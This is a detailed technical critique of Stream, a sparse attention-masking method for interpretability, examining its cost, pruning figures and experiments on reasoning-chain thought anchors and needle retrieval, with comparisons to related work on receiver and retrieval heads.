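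Larger key blocks make the search slightly less likely to miss a strong key. HiP's 2024 default read runs of 2 keys, but Stream with blocks of 32 reads all 32 keys in a representative block, so it cannot miss a strong key among them. Most of the text still goes unread. At 10,000 tokens with *k* = 10, the first round of the search for the last query block has 20 pieces of about 16 blocks each, and Stream reads one block in each piece.

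Like HiP, Stream leaves the first three layers dense. Rosser and colleagues repeated HiP's test of this choice, measuring the best *k* and the perplexity at that *k* at different layer depths. They conclude that three is right.

### Choosing *k* by the model's output

HiP's users pick *k* as a compromise between speed and accuracy. Rosser and colleagues want the smallest mask that still reproduces the model's behaviour, which they define as generating the same next two tokens as the dense model. They look for the smallest such *k* by binary search, moving to smaller values if the tokens match and to larger ones if they don't. At 10,000 tokens, *k* has about 310 possible values, so the search takes up to nine passes.

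They chose matching tokens over perplexity because there is no obvious level at which perplexity becomes too high. In their test of the criterion, average perplexity fell as *k* rose and more tokens matched. Once *k* was large enough for two matches, the model typically recovered its whole original output at any larger *k* as well. This is good evidence that two tokens are a workable cut-off in the cases they tried. But binary search finds the smallest working *k* only if every larger value works too, and "typically" leaves room for exceptions.

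There is reason to expect exceptions, because changing *k* moves the chunk boundaries, so a larger mask need not contain the smaller one. Suppose a text has 16 key blocks, and only block 9 matters to the last query block, with by far the highest score. With *k* = 2, the first chunks are blocks 1–4, 5–8, 9–12 and 13–16. Block 9 represents its own chunk, so Stream scores it and keeps it to the end. With *k* = 3, the first chunks are 1–2, 3–5, 6–7, 8–10, 11–12 and 13–16. Block 8 now represents the chunk that contains block 9. If block 8's score is not among the top three, Stream drops the whole chunk, and the larger mask lacks the one link that matters.

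If the output can match at one *k* but not at a larger one, the search can return a value that is too large. For example, if the output matches only at *k* = 3, at 5, and at everything from 9 up, a binary search from 1 to 16 tries 8, 12, 10 and 9 and reports 9, three times the true minimum. The reported *k* always works and *k* − 1 does not, but a much smaller value may also work. Testing every small *k* directly would catch this and take little compute.

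The criterion is easier to meet for some next tokens than for others. If the text breaks off in the middle of a stock phrase, the last few words are enough to predict the next two tokens, and a mask with almost no long-range links will pass, much as StreamingLLM did on MMLU. Two matching tokens are much stronger evidence when the text ends just before the model has to produce a planted fact. The result also applies only to that position, since the model may need different links fifty tokens later.

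All heads and all rows share the same *k*, so if one head needs its fifth-ranked block, every other head must also keep five blocks, including heads that use only one. In *Twilight*, Lin, Tang and colleagues criticise fixed budgets in sparse attention generally because the right number of tokens varies, and they prune by top-p selection instead. In a mask for interpretability, top-p would let a head with one strong link show only that link.

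### Pruning percentages and their denominator

Rosser and colleagues report that Stream prunes 97 to 99 percent of "attention links" in chains of reasoning and 90 to 96 percent in retrieval tests. These percentages depend on which links count towards the total. For example, a model in their retrieval test succeeds with 32 blocks and *k* = 6. At that setting, the first six rows of the mask keep 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 blocks, for a total of 21, and the other 26 rows keep 6 each, for a total of 156. The whole mask therefore keeps 177 blocks.

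| Total | Blocks in the total | Kept | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full square | 1,024 | 17% | 83% |
| Pairs the causal mask permits | 528 | 34% | 66% |

When pruning is measured against the full square of token pairs, even dense attention counts as 48 percent pruned, because the causal mask rules out almost half the pairs before any search begins. In a long text with a small *k*, the share of permitted pairs kept is about twice the share of the full square kept. If the published 97 to 99 percent refers to the square, Stream removed 94 to 98 percent of the links the heads could have used. That leaves about twice as many links to read as there would be if the figure referred only to permitted pairs.

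The dense layers also limit the share of links that Stream can prune overall. In a model with 30 layers, three dense layers hold a tenth of all links, so pruning the rest can remove at most 90 percent of the total. Figures of 97 to 99 percent can only describe the layers that Stream prunes.

### Time

Dividing the cost of the tree search by that of dense attention gives Stream's share of the dense work, here for the last query block in a text of *n* key blocks:

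$$\frac{2k}{n}\,\log_2\frac{n}{k}$$

As with HiP, time is near-linear only if *k* stays fixed. If *k* grows in proportion to the text, the share stays constant:

| *k* as a share of the text's blocks | Share of the dense scores computed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 13% |
| 3% | 30% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 25% | 100% |

Keeping a quarter of the blocks saves nothing. The printed algorithm does worse than the table suggests because it runs about log₂ *n* rounds, even if the pieces shrink to single blocks sooner. For *k* = 10 at 10,000 tokens, it runs nine rounds when five are enough.

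The amount of computation therefore depends mainly on how *k* grows in practice, which the published figures only hint at. If *k* stayed the same while a text grew from 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, the pruned share would rise from 97 to 99 percent, which matches the range for chains of reasoning. In the retrieval tests, pruning 96 percent at 20,000 tokens corresponds to a *k* of about 25 or 13, depending on the denominator, compared with the 6 that sufficed at 1,000 tokens. So a text 20 times as long needed perhaps two to four times as many blocks. That is far slower than proportional growth, but *k* did not stay constant, and a few texts can't establish a trend.

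The search for *k* also takes quadratic compute if it starts in the middle of the range, as binary searches usually do. Its first pass then keeps half of all blocks and computes as many scores as dense attention, however small the final *k* is. Starting from 1 and doubling until the output matches would avoid this. The three dense layers are also quadratic, as in HiP, except in a model such as Gemma 3 4B, whose first three layers are all local.

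Rosser and colleagues timed Stream at different text lengths, block sizes and values of *k*, and fitted curves of the form *T* log *T*. The average R² was 0.73, so the curves left over a quarter of the variation in running time unexplained. They give no figure for a quadratic curve for comparison. They report that one pass with Stream takes less time than two ordinary passes, so nine passes to find *k* could take almost as long as 18 ordinary ones. They also say the code runs slower than they would like because they have not tuned it to any particular hardware. At the lengths they tested, up to 20,000 tokens, a user would notice little saving from the algorithm's theoretical near-linear growth.

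### Memory

For chains of reasoning of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, the masks take 28,000 to 68,000 times less memory than the dense patterns. Treating each block of 32 × 32 token pairs as one entry reduces memory by a factor of 1,024, and pruning reduces it by a further factor of 27 to 66.

Averaging the dense pattern over blocks also reduces its size by a factor of 1,024, without any search. At 10,000 tokens, one head's full pattern takes 200 megabytes, its block averages take about 0.2 megabytes, and Stream's mask takes a few kilobytes. Block averages for 300 heads would fit in 60 megabytes, so the extra pruning isn't needed to save storage at this length. It becomes useful for much longer texts. At a million tokens, the block averages would take about 2 gigabytes per head, while a mask with *k* = 25 would take about 3 megabytes.

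Storing the finished mask takes linear space when *k* is fixed, but computing it may take more. The printed algorithm takes the causal mask as a full *T* × *T* table. At one byte per entry, this table needs 10 gigabytes at 100,000 tokens and a terabyte at a million, the length for which Rosser and colleagues say they designed the framework. A program can easily avoid storing the table by comparing the two positions in a pair to check whether the mask permits it.

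A bigger concern is that the method may still build full attention patterns. Its second step applies the masks to "the full attention patterns". This could mean computing only the blocks the masks keep (which uses little memory) or building each head's full pattern and then blanking out most of it (which brings back the memory problem). The case studies also used dense patterns, averaged over blocks, to decide which heads to look at, so avoiding dense patterns altogether would require another way to choose heads.

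Measured memory use does not settle the matter either, because the reported straight-line fits cannot distinguish linear from quadratic growth. Rosser and colleagues fitted straight lines to GPU memory against text length and got an average R² of 0.93. Memory use that grows exactly with the square of the length, measured at evenly spaced lengths from near zero, would give a straight-line fit with an R² of about 0.94. A quadratic fit to the same measurements would have been more informative.

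### Sufficient links and necessary links

When the pruned model reproduces the two tokens, the kept links were sufficient to produce them, together with the dense layers and everything else Stream left unchanged. This doesn't show that any particular link was necessary. Some links are kept only because every row has *k* places to fill, and others may be redundant. For example, if a text states a fact twice, a mask that keeps only the first statement can pass the output test, even though the full model might still give the same answer with that statement deleted.

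The mask is not the smallest sufficient set either. The search compares masks for different values of *k*, each of which keeps the same number of blocks in every full row, and never tries removing individual links. Showing that a link is necessary requires removing it and running the model again. At 10,000 tokens with *k* = 5, each head keeps about 1,550 blocks, so testing them all separately in a model with 300 heads would take about 470,000 runs. Stream could reduce the candidates from about 49,000 permitted blocks per head to 1,550, and a researcher could then cut the most interesting ones, or whole groups, though any links the search missed would go untested.

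If Stream applies each layer's mask in the same pass that computes it, a head in layer 20 receives input from layers that have already lost most of their attention links, so its queries and keys differ from those in the original model. Even if the masked and original models output the same token, their intermediate heads may have attended to different places. Computing all the masks in a dense pass first and applying them in a second pass would remove this doubt but lose the time savings.

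### Weight and influence

Stream ranks blocks using only queries and keys, not the values, which carry the content. Suppose a query gives a weight of 0.9 to a sink with the value vector (0.01, 0), and 0.1 to a key with the value vector (0, 5). The output is (0.009, 0.5), nearly all of it from the key with the small weight. With *k* = 1, Stream keeps the sink and drops the other key, and with it the content. If that content matters for the next two tokens, the output test fails and the search tries *k* = 2, which keeps both.

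With this test, the mask now includes the important link. But a mask of ones and zeros shows the two links as equal, and a version shaded by weight shows the sink as nine times stronger, so a reader who follows the brightest link would choose the wrong one. Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector would rank them correctly, with 0.009 for the sink and 0.5 for the important link, although that still ignores what later layers do with the result.

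Experiments on trained models support the same conclusion. Serrano and Smith (2019) found that removing the tokens with the most weight often leaves a prediction unchanged, and Jain and Wallace (2019) found that different attention distributions can lead to identical predictions. Ren, Sun and colleagues (2026) cite both results in *Understanding Sparse Attention Selectivity in Long-Context Foundation Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*. They add that weights measured under sparse attention shift whenever the method drops a block, so pruning alters the measurement that should reveal its effects.

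They measured influence by intervention instead. In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they forced a block-sparse attention method to use either the blocks with evidence for the right answer or the blocks with evidence for a wrong one. They tested each model on a lookup task and on SciFact, a benchmark for checking scientific claims, at two levels of pruning, which gave 16 combinations. The wrong evidence reliably pushed the model towards the wrong answer in 13 of them and had no clear effect in the other three. The largest shift, 2.08 in log-odds, multiplied the odds of the wrong answer against the right one by about eight. Replaying the method's own choice of blocks changed no answers, so the replay itself did not cause the shifts.

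A second experiment by Ren and colleagues bears more directly on Stream's output test. They put short passages into the prompt, one with the right answer's label, one with a wrong label and one with only filler, and compared how far a label moved the model's answer under sparse and dense attention. On the lookup task with Qwen3-8B, the label had less influence under sparse attention than under dense attention when the method dropped a quarter of the blocks (a difference of −0.31), but more when it dropped three quarters (+0.93). With Llama 3.1 8B, it had less influence at both levels. The effects had opposite signs in different models and tasks, so they largely cancelled out, and three tests that pooled all the cases found no overall effect.

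Checking only whether the output tokens match can miss changes of this size. If the right token leads its nearest rival by 3 in log-odds and pruning shifts that lead by 0.93, the model still produces the same token, and Stream's criterion counts the mask as faithful. The size of the shifts in Stream is unknown. Stream keeps only a few percent of the blocks, while the most aggressive setting in these experiments kept a quarter. The direction of the effect also varied. On SciFact, the effect for Qwen3-8B went from +0.19 to −0.08 as pruning increased, although the uncertainty range for the second figure includes zero.

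Rosser and colleagues make no causal claims for Stream. They also point out that it covers only attention. It leaves out the MLP layers, which transform each token's vector separately, and the residual connections, which carry that vector from one layer to the next. Once a head has copied a fact into a later token, the residual connections can hold it there for many layers, and a head in a later layer can read it from the copy. The mask then shows a link to the token that holds the copy, but not where the fact came from or what the MLP layers did to it on the way.

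The Stream paper says that the true validation of the method would be a new discovery made with it. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a discovery or an independent replication of Stream.

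## Stream on chains of reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. Rosser and colleagues first tested Stream on these chains, to see whether its masks would reveal the passages that steer the rest of the reasoning. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) had already looked for such passages with dense attention in *Thought Anchors*, which defines a thought anchor as a sentence with an outsized influence on the reasoning that follows.

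Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model with 1,920 attention heads. They picked ten competition problems from the MATH dataset, each of which the model solves 25 to 75 percent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

### Influence measured by resampling

To measure a sentence's influence on the answer, Bogdan and colleagues cut off the reasoning just before that sentence and let the model continue 100 times. They discard continuations that begin with a paraphrase of the missing sentence, then compare the remaining final answers with those from 100 continuations that keep the sentence. The sentence's counterfactual importance is the KL divergence between the two distributions of answers, which measures how much they differ.

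In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplies five digits by four and gets 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. In sentence 13 it proposes converting the number to decimal instead. That gives 419,430, which has 19 binary digits because it lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹. The chance of a correct final answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and rises sharply at sentence 13.

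Across the 20 texts, sentences that state a plan or express doubt had higher counterfactual importance than sentences that recall facts or calculate. Once the model has written that it will convert to decimal, the arithmetic follows almost automatically, so resampling one step changes little.

### Receiver heads and kurtosis

Resampling ignores the inside of the model. To find anchors from attention, Bogdan and colleagues average each head's attention pattern over pairs of sentences, then compute how much attention each sentence receives on average from later ones. They count only pairs at least four sentences apart, since most heads attend strongly to nearby text. The result is one number per sentence for each head. A receiver head is one that gives a few sentences far more attention than the rest, and they identify such heads by the kurtosis of these numbers:

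$$\text{kurtosis}=\frac{\frac1n\sum_j(x_j-\bar x)^4}{\left(\frac1n\sum_j(x_j-\bar x)^2\right)^2}$$

For example, with ten sentences, one head might give five of them 1 percent each and the other five 3 percent. Every value is 1 away from the mean of 2, so the kurtosis is 1. A second head might give nine sentences 1 percent each and the tenth 11 percent. The mean is still 2, but the average squared distance from it is 9 and the average fourth power is 657, so the kurtosis is 657/81, or about 8.1, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

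Kurtosis depends only on the shape of the distribution. If the second head gave its top sentence 1.1 percent instead of 11, its kurtosis would still be 8.1. That is the highest value possible with ten sentences, and any head that gives one sentence more attention than the rest, and the rest equal attention, will reach it. The maximum is just over *n* − 2 for *n* sentences, so values from texts of different lengths are not comparable. An attention sink at the start of the text can produce such a peak, so a search for high kurtosis may pick out heads that mostly attend to a sink.

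The receiver heads in the 14B model were fairly consistent. Heads' kurtosis scores on half the problems correlated at 0.67 with their scores on the other half. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also tended to attend most to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads. But randomly chosen heads correlated at 0.45, so much of the similarity probably comes from something all heads share, such as the effect of a sentence's position.

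### Whether attention finds the sentences that matter

Bogdan and colleagues compared receiver-head attention with two interventions. The first was resampling, this time to measure a sentence's effect on later sentences instead of on the answer. In the second, they blocked all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. In the binary problem, this linked sentence 12, where the model doubts its first answer, to sentence 66, where it explains the mistake.

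The rank correlation between receiver-head attention and the resampling measure averaged 0.22, and it was positive in 18 of the 20 texts. With the blocking measure, it averaged 0.19. These correlations are real but weak, so a sentence that receives a lot of attention is only somewhat more likely than others to matter. They are weak partly because the measures are noisy. The resampling and blocking measures correlated with each other at only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

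Blocking attention gives the model an input unlike anything in its training, as Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) objects that the method removes only one sentence at a time. If two sentences state the same result, blocking either one may have little effect even though the model needs one of them. The paper also objects that the method measures changes in the whole distribution of possible next tokens instead of the effect on the sentence the model wrote.

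A further experiment tested the heads directly by switching them off and measuring accuracy on 32 problems. The intact model scored 64 percent. Accuracy fell to 28 percent without the 512 highest-kurtosis heads, and to 37 percent without 512 other heads from the same layers. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.02), but 512 heads are more than a quarter of the model's heads. With only 256 heads off, the scores were 49 percent for the highest-kurtosis heads and 53 percent for the others, too close to tell apart. Receiver heads therefore seem somewhat more important than others as a large group, but this is weak evidence about any single head.

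A later short project on legal reasoning, *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, also found only a weak correlation between attention and causal importance. Its anchors were mostly sentences that retrieve facts, so planning may be prominent only in mathematics. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports many planning and self-reflective anchors in a 7B model from the same family as the 14B one, but it defines anchors by receiver-head attention, so it cannot test whether sentences that receive this attention are influential.

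### How Stream's experiment differs

Rosser and colleagues used the same design with a much smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They ran it ten times on each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 and again selected ten problems that it solved 25 to 75 percent of the time.

| | Bogdan and colleagues | Rosser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Model size** | 14 billion parameters | 1.5 billion |
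| **Length of text** | 4,208 tokens on average | 3,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens |
| **Unit of text** | Sentence | Chunk of 32 tokens |
| **Labels per unit** | One or more | One |
| **Choice of heads** | Highest kurtosis, averaged over texts | Highest maximum kurtosis, at several lengths |
| **Interventions on the text** | Resampling and blocked attention | None |

GPT-4o labelled the units in both studies using eight categories: problem setup, planning, fact retrieval, computation, uncertainty, consolidation of results, self-checking and final answer. Sentences in the earlier study averaged 29 tokens, so chunks of 32 are about the right size. But one chunk can hold the end of a calculation and the start of "Wait, let me check my calculations again", and GPT-4o must give it a single label. Many anchors are short remarks of this kind, so the chunks mix the sentences that matter most here with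 the text around them.

### Peaks in the masks

Even with 97 to 99 percent of the links pruned, Rosser and colleagues report, the peaks in how much attention each chunk receives remain visible. Problem setup and final answer had the strongest peaks throughout. In longer texts, planning, uncertainty and self-checking also stood out, while computation dominated in shorter ones. Resampling in the 14B model ranked these categories quite differently:

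| Category | Influence on the answer (resampling, 14B) | Attention received (Stream study, 1.5B) |
|---|---|---|
| Problem setup | Moderate to high | Strongest peaks |
| Planning | High | Peaks in longer texts |
| Uncertainty | High | Peaks in longer texts |
| Self-checking | Lower | Peaks in longer texts |
| Computation | Lower | Peaks in shorter texts |
| Final answer | Lowest | Strongest peaks |

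The final answer has the lowest influence because the earlier reasoning has usually settled it. Rosser and colleagues suggest that the two strongest peaks come from attention sinks at the start and nearby-token effects at the end. To illustrate the effect at the end, suppose a text has 100 chunks and each sends 30 percent of its attention to the chunk just before it. This adds 0.6 percentage points to the average attention chunk 50 receives from later chunks, because there are 50 of them, but 30 points for chunk 99, which has a single later chunk. Ignoring close pairs, as the earlier study did, removes this advantage, but the Stream paper doesn't mention doing so.

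The remaining interesting result is for planning, uncertainty and self-checking, which receiver heads in the 14B model also favoured. The agreement is encouraging, but it comes from ten problems and from plots without error bars. It's also unclear which texts the category plot shows. Its caption gives lengths of 1,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tokens, as in the paper's retrieval experiment, but the text on reasoning describes lengths of 3,000, 6,000 and 10,000.

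Rosser and colleagues support the claim that Stream finds the same structures as dense attention by showing the patterns side by side. They report no measure of agreement, such as a rank correlation between the two sets of chunk scores or the overlap between their top ten chunks. This matters because patterns that look similar can have different main peaks. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) ranked sentences by receiver-style attention before and after renormalising the attention over content. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.75, so about seven in eight pairs of sentences came in the same order, yet the top sentence changed in 40 percent of problems. Both rankings used dense attention, so pruning could add further disagreement.

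Stream's search can also favour some chunks because of their position. Every query block starts from the same pieces, so they all score the block at the start of each piece, while a strong block in the middle can be missed in many rows at once. Adding up the rows does not average this error away, so some peaks in the mask may reflect where the splits fall. Repeating the search with shifted splits, as was done for HiP, would show which peaks are stable.

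### Choosing heads without the dense pattern

Rosser and colleagues selected candidate heads by the kurtosis of dense block averages, so the whole experiment still took quadratic time. A researcher can read the anchors directly from those averages, which made running Stream extra work at these lengths. For much longer texts, where Stream should help most, selecting heads this way would still take quadratic time.

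Choosing the heads on short texts instead and reusing them on long ones may not work, because Rosser and colleagues found different receiver heads at different lengths, and receiver heads became harder to identify as texts grew. Their selection rule may cause part of this instability, because it takes a maximum over a few texts, which is more sensitive to one unusual text than an average is. The 0.67 correlation in the 14B model suggests that averaging over more problems could help, although that test compared different problems and did not vary length systematically.

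Another option, which needs no dense pattern, is to compute kurtosis from the masks by counting how many query blocks keep each key block. However, every full row keeps *k* blocks whether the head concentrates its attention or spreads it evenly, so the counts lose some of the difference that kurtosis is supposed to detect. Masks weighted by score would retain more of it. The Stream paper already produces such masks but doesn't use them to select heads.

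### The cost of monitoring a chain of thought

Rosser and colleagues hope that Stream will make chain-of-thought monitoring practical on consumer hardware. Monitoring means checking a model's written reasoning for errors or signs of unwanted behaviour. That reasoning may leave out what drove the answer, so a record of which passages the model used could help a monitor decide where to look.

Reading attention patterns already took less compute than the other ways to find anchors, because it needs only the one pass that processes the text. For a text of 144 sentences, blocking attention to each sentence takes 144 passes through the model. Resampling takes about 14,400 continuations, or some 30 million generated tokens if each runs for half the length of the original. Stream reduces the compute needed to read attention patterns, so its saving becomes important only for texts much longer than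 those in this experiment. For such texts, its masks could give a monitor a shortlist of passages to test by intervention. The experiment doesn't show how often the shortlist would include the passage that matters, and it used maths problems with no misbehaviour to detect.

Some of the researchers who developed thought anchors have since put more weight on resampling. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) argue that interpreting a model's reasoning requires resampling, because the text up to any sentence could have continued in many ways. A Stream mask describes only the one continuation that the model wrote.

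*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* takes another approach to monitoring with little compute. It trains probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations, to predict the importance of each sentence, and reports that they do so reliably. The training labels come from resampling, which takes a lot of compute, but a trained probe can score new texts without further resampling. For a probe that reads one vector per token, compute grows only linearly with the length of the text, and the probe needs no attention patterns.

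## Stream on retrieving a planted fact

In a needle task, the experimenter plants a fact, the needle, in a long text and asks for it at the end. The model can answer reliably only if information travels from the needle to the last token, so the experimenter knows beforehand which passage the model needs, unlike in a chain of thought. Rosser and colleagues used such a task for Stream's second test, with the one-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 1B and texts of 1,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tokens.

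### The task

Rosser and colleagues generated their texts with *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which plants a sentence, or needle, such as "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345" in repeated filler sentences or essays. The question at the end repeats the key, here "long-context", and the model has to supply the value, which can be a word, a seven-digit number or a 32-digit identifier. Harder versions add needles with other keys as distractors or ask for several values. Rosser and colleagues describe a single needle but don't say which version they used.

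RULER also puts the opening words of the answer into the prompt, so the model should produce the value almost at once, at a position where Stream's two-token test is strictest. However, the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* describes a tokenizer that splits numbers into single digits. If the value was a seven-digit number, two tokens cover at most two of its digits, so a mask can pass the test and still lose the remaining digits.

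### Which heads can reach the needle

Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers with 4 heads each. As in the 4B version, every sixth layer is global (layers 6, 12, 18 and 24), so only 16 of the 104 heads can attend to the whole text. The technical report lists a window of 1,024 tokens for the other heads, but a copy of the 1B model's configuration on Hugging Face sets it to 512. With a 512-token window, a local head reaches back 511 tokens.

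Information can travel further than that in stages, if one layer moves it 500 tokens and a later layer moves it again. For a needle in the middle of the text, the local layers alone would need this many stages:

| Length of text | Distance from needle to answer | Local layers needed, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 10 |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 20 |

A chain of 10 or 20 stages could in theory connect the answer to the needle, but a single link in a global head can connect them directly. In the two longer texts, a researcher looking for that direct link can therefore start with 16 heads. In the shortest text, every head in the model can link the answer directly to a needle in the middle, so the layout barely narrows the search.

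The window also limits how much Stream can prune. With blocks of 32 tokens, a query block in a local head can attend to at most 17 key blocks. Once *k* reaches 17, Stream keeps all of them and prunes only the global heads. At 20,000 tokens, the published percentages imply a *k* of about 13 to 25, so local heads lose at most a quarter of their permitted links.

### The masks at three lengths

Rosser and colleagues report that Stream discards 90 to 96 percent of attention links, depending on which links count towards the total, and that the critical path to the needle stays intact and clearly visible. For each length, they plot one head's mask and mark the needle with a vertical line.

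They chose *k* with a search that accepts only masks with which the model still produces the needle's tokens. The model can't do that, except by luck, if every path is gone, so the choice of *k* already implies that some path survives. The plots could add evidence about where the path runs, but each shows only the head with the highest kurtosis. Kurtosis picks out heads that concentrate their attention on a few blocks, so a bright column was likely from the start. If the column falls on the needle, then later blocks attend to the needle in that head, but this doesn't show whether the answer depends on those links.

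The lengths are also fairly gentle. HiP began to lose isolated passkeys somewhere between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, and this experiment stops at 20,000.

### Needles late in the text

In a second experiment, Rosser and colleagues varied the needle's depth, the length of the text and the amount of pruning. With Stream, retrieval got worse towards the end of the text. In texts above 8,000 tokens, the model failed on late needles but retrieved early ones more reliably. This differs from a common pattern in language models, which often find facts near the start or end of a text more easily than facts in the middle.

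They attribute this to the fixed *k*, which prunes the largest share of permitted blocks for late queries. In a text of 250 blocks with *k* = 25, a global head keeps half of the permitted blocks for query block 50 and a tenth for query block 250.

This explanation is incomplete. The question comes at the end of the text wherever the needle is, so the rows that have to produce the answer lose the same number of links for an early needle as for a late one. A fixed *k* can therefore favour early needles only through the rows between the needle and the question. This may well happen, because the blocks just after an early needle keep most of their links and can copy the fact to later positions, whereas only heavily pruned rows follow a needle in block 225. But the local heads, which Stream leaves whole at *k* = 25, can also reach a needle within 511 tokens of the question, so the very last needles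 should be among the least affected by pruning.

The amount of pruning in this experiment is unclear too. Rosser and colleagues set *k* through a parameter *s*, which they call effective sparsity, with *b* as the block size:

$$k=\left\lfloor 1+\left(\frac{T}{b}-1\right)s\right\rfloor$$

Their text says that a larger *s* means more pruning. In the formula, a larger *s* gives a larger *k*, which means less. Perhaps the formula should have 1 − *s* in place of *s*. For 8,000 tokens, or 250 blocks, the two versions give:

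| *s* | *k* by the printed formula | *k* with 1 − *s* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 225 |
| 0.5 | 125 | 125 |
| 0.9 | 225 | 25 |

The failures occur at *s* of 0.1 and above. By the printed formula, the model would then fail with 25 blocks or more per row and do better with fewer, which makes little sense. With 1 − *s* instead, it would begin to fail when Stream removes only a tenth of the blocks, although the same model succeeded in the other runs with over 90 percent of the links removed. Under both versions *k* grows in proportion to the text, so the last row keeps about the same share of its blocks at 4,000 tokens as at 16,000, and the fixed *k* can't explain why the failures start at 8,000. I would conclude from the experiment only that retrieval seems to suffer more when the needle is late in the text.

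### Routes from the needle to the answer

The third experiment tries to map the needle's path to the output. On a text of 1,000 tokens with the needle near the middle, the model retrieved the value with *k* = 6 and failed with *k* = 3. Rosser and colleagues subtracted the *k* = 3 masks from the *k* = 6 masks in every layer and head, leaving the links that only the successful run kept. They then drew these links as a graph of text blocks across the layers and marked in red every route from the needle to the output.

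The red routes mostly pass through either blocks 18 and 19, roughly 100 tokens past the middle of the text, or the last few blocks. Routes through the last few blocks are expected because the question is there. Its tokens can attend to the needle, and the final token can get the value from them. It is more surprising that routes pass through blocks 18 and 19, which hold only filler.

Raising *k* from 3 to 6 admits many more links, whether or not they relate to the needle. With 32 blocks, each head's mask grows from 93 links to 177, so subtracting the smaller mask from the larger leaves at least 84. If Stream left the first three layers dense as usual, it pruned 92 heads, which gives more than 7,700 links in total.

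With so many links, routes from the needle to the output appear by chance. Suppose each local head picked its three extra blocks at random from the 17 permitted ones. The chance that at least one of a layer's four heads links the last block to the needle's block is

$$1-\left(\frac{14}{17}\right)^4\approx 0.54$$

Stream prunes 19 local layers, so about ten of them would contain a direct link. A route through block 18 needs block 18 to attend to the needle in one layer and the last block to attend to block 18 in a later one. There are 171 such pairs of layers, and about 50 would have both links, so the mere presence of a route through blocks 18 and 19 isn't meaningful. The dominance of two routes may still be, because real heads don't choose at random and the drawing weights its routes by score.

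The search may also favour one of these blocks. With *k* = 6 and 32 blocks, the first round splits the text into 12 pieces and scores the first block of each, including the nineteenth block (number 18 counting from 0, or 19 counting from 1). With *k* = 3, the first round skips that block. Every late query block therefore scores it in the successful run, but in the failed run only if the surrounding piece is kept. This may be a coincidence, since about three quarters of all neighbouring pairs contain one of these 12 first blocks, but it is a reason to rerun the search with shifted splits.

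Subtraction can also hide part of the true route. If the question's link to the needle is in both sets of masks and only the final token's link to the question is new, the drawing omits the first half of the route. Some of the new links may also be effects of retrieval. Once the value has reached a block in the successful run, heads in later layers may attend to that block because of what it now contains. Comparing *k* = 6 with *k* = 5 would at least reduce the clutter. If 6 is the smallest value that works, the failed run at *k* = 5 could differ by as few as 27 links per head.

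### Control runs

Rosser and colleagues did not remove any of the red links to see whether retrieval fails. A few more runs would separate the explanations:

| Run | Expected result if the red routes carry the value |
|---|---|
| Remove the red links from the *k* = 6 masks, then equally many others instead | Retrieval fails only without the red links |
| Add the red links to the *k* = 3 masks, then equally many others instead | Only the red links restore retrieval |
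| Replace the needle with filler and subtract again | The routes vanish or weaken |
| Move the needle and shift the splits | The routes follow the needle |

The first run matters most because it tests the links directly. Rosser and colleagues also see high attention to early tokens where the needle's information passes to the output, and suggest that these sinks keep the information from blending into the rest of the text. Sinks occur in most heads on most texts, so the third run, on a text without a needle, would show whether these sinks have anything to do with retrieval.

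All of this would take only a few passes of a 1B model over 1,000 tokens. Repeating it at 10,000 tokens would be more informative, because at that length the layout lets only the 16 global heads make the long jump.

### Retrieval heads

Earlier work on needle tasks did include an intervention, but on whole heads rather than links. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that copy the needle into the answer. Each time the model generated a token, they checked which earlier token got the head's largest attention weight. The head scored a hit if that token was in the needle and matched the generated token. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens it copies this way, so a head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9.

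They averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, using three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and 10 depths. They called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. In models from four families, 3 to 6 percent of heads qualified, while 45 to 73 percent never copied anything. Fine-tuned versions of a model had mostly the same retrieval heads as the original.

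Masking, or switching off, the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5 percent of the total, lowered every model's needle score to below 50 out of 100. Masking 50 random heads lowered scores much less. With only the strongest retrieval heads masked, the model often recalled part of the needle, for example that one should eat a sandwich in San Francisco but not in which park. With more heads masked, it made up an answer. On questions about recent news articles, masking retrieval heads lowered the score by 9.2 and 23.1 percent in two settings, while masking random heads had no significant effect.

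This is much stronger evidence than the route drawing, because the comparison with random heads rules out the possibility that removing any 50 heads would have the same effect. These heads may still do more than retrieve. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B scored below 10 percent on MATH-500, a set of short problems, after they masked more than 60 of its retrieval heads, compared with 53 percent for the intact model. General damage to the model may therefore account for part of a failure on a needle task.

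### Later findings on retrieval heads

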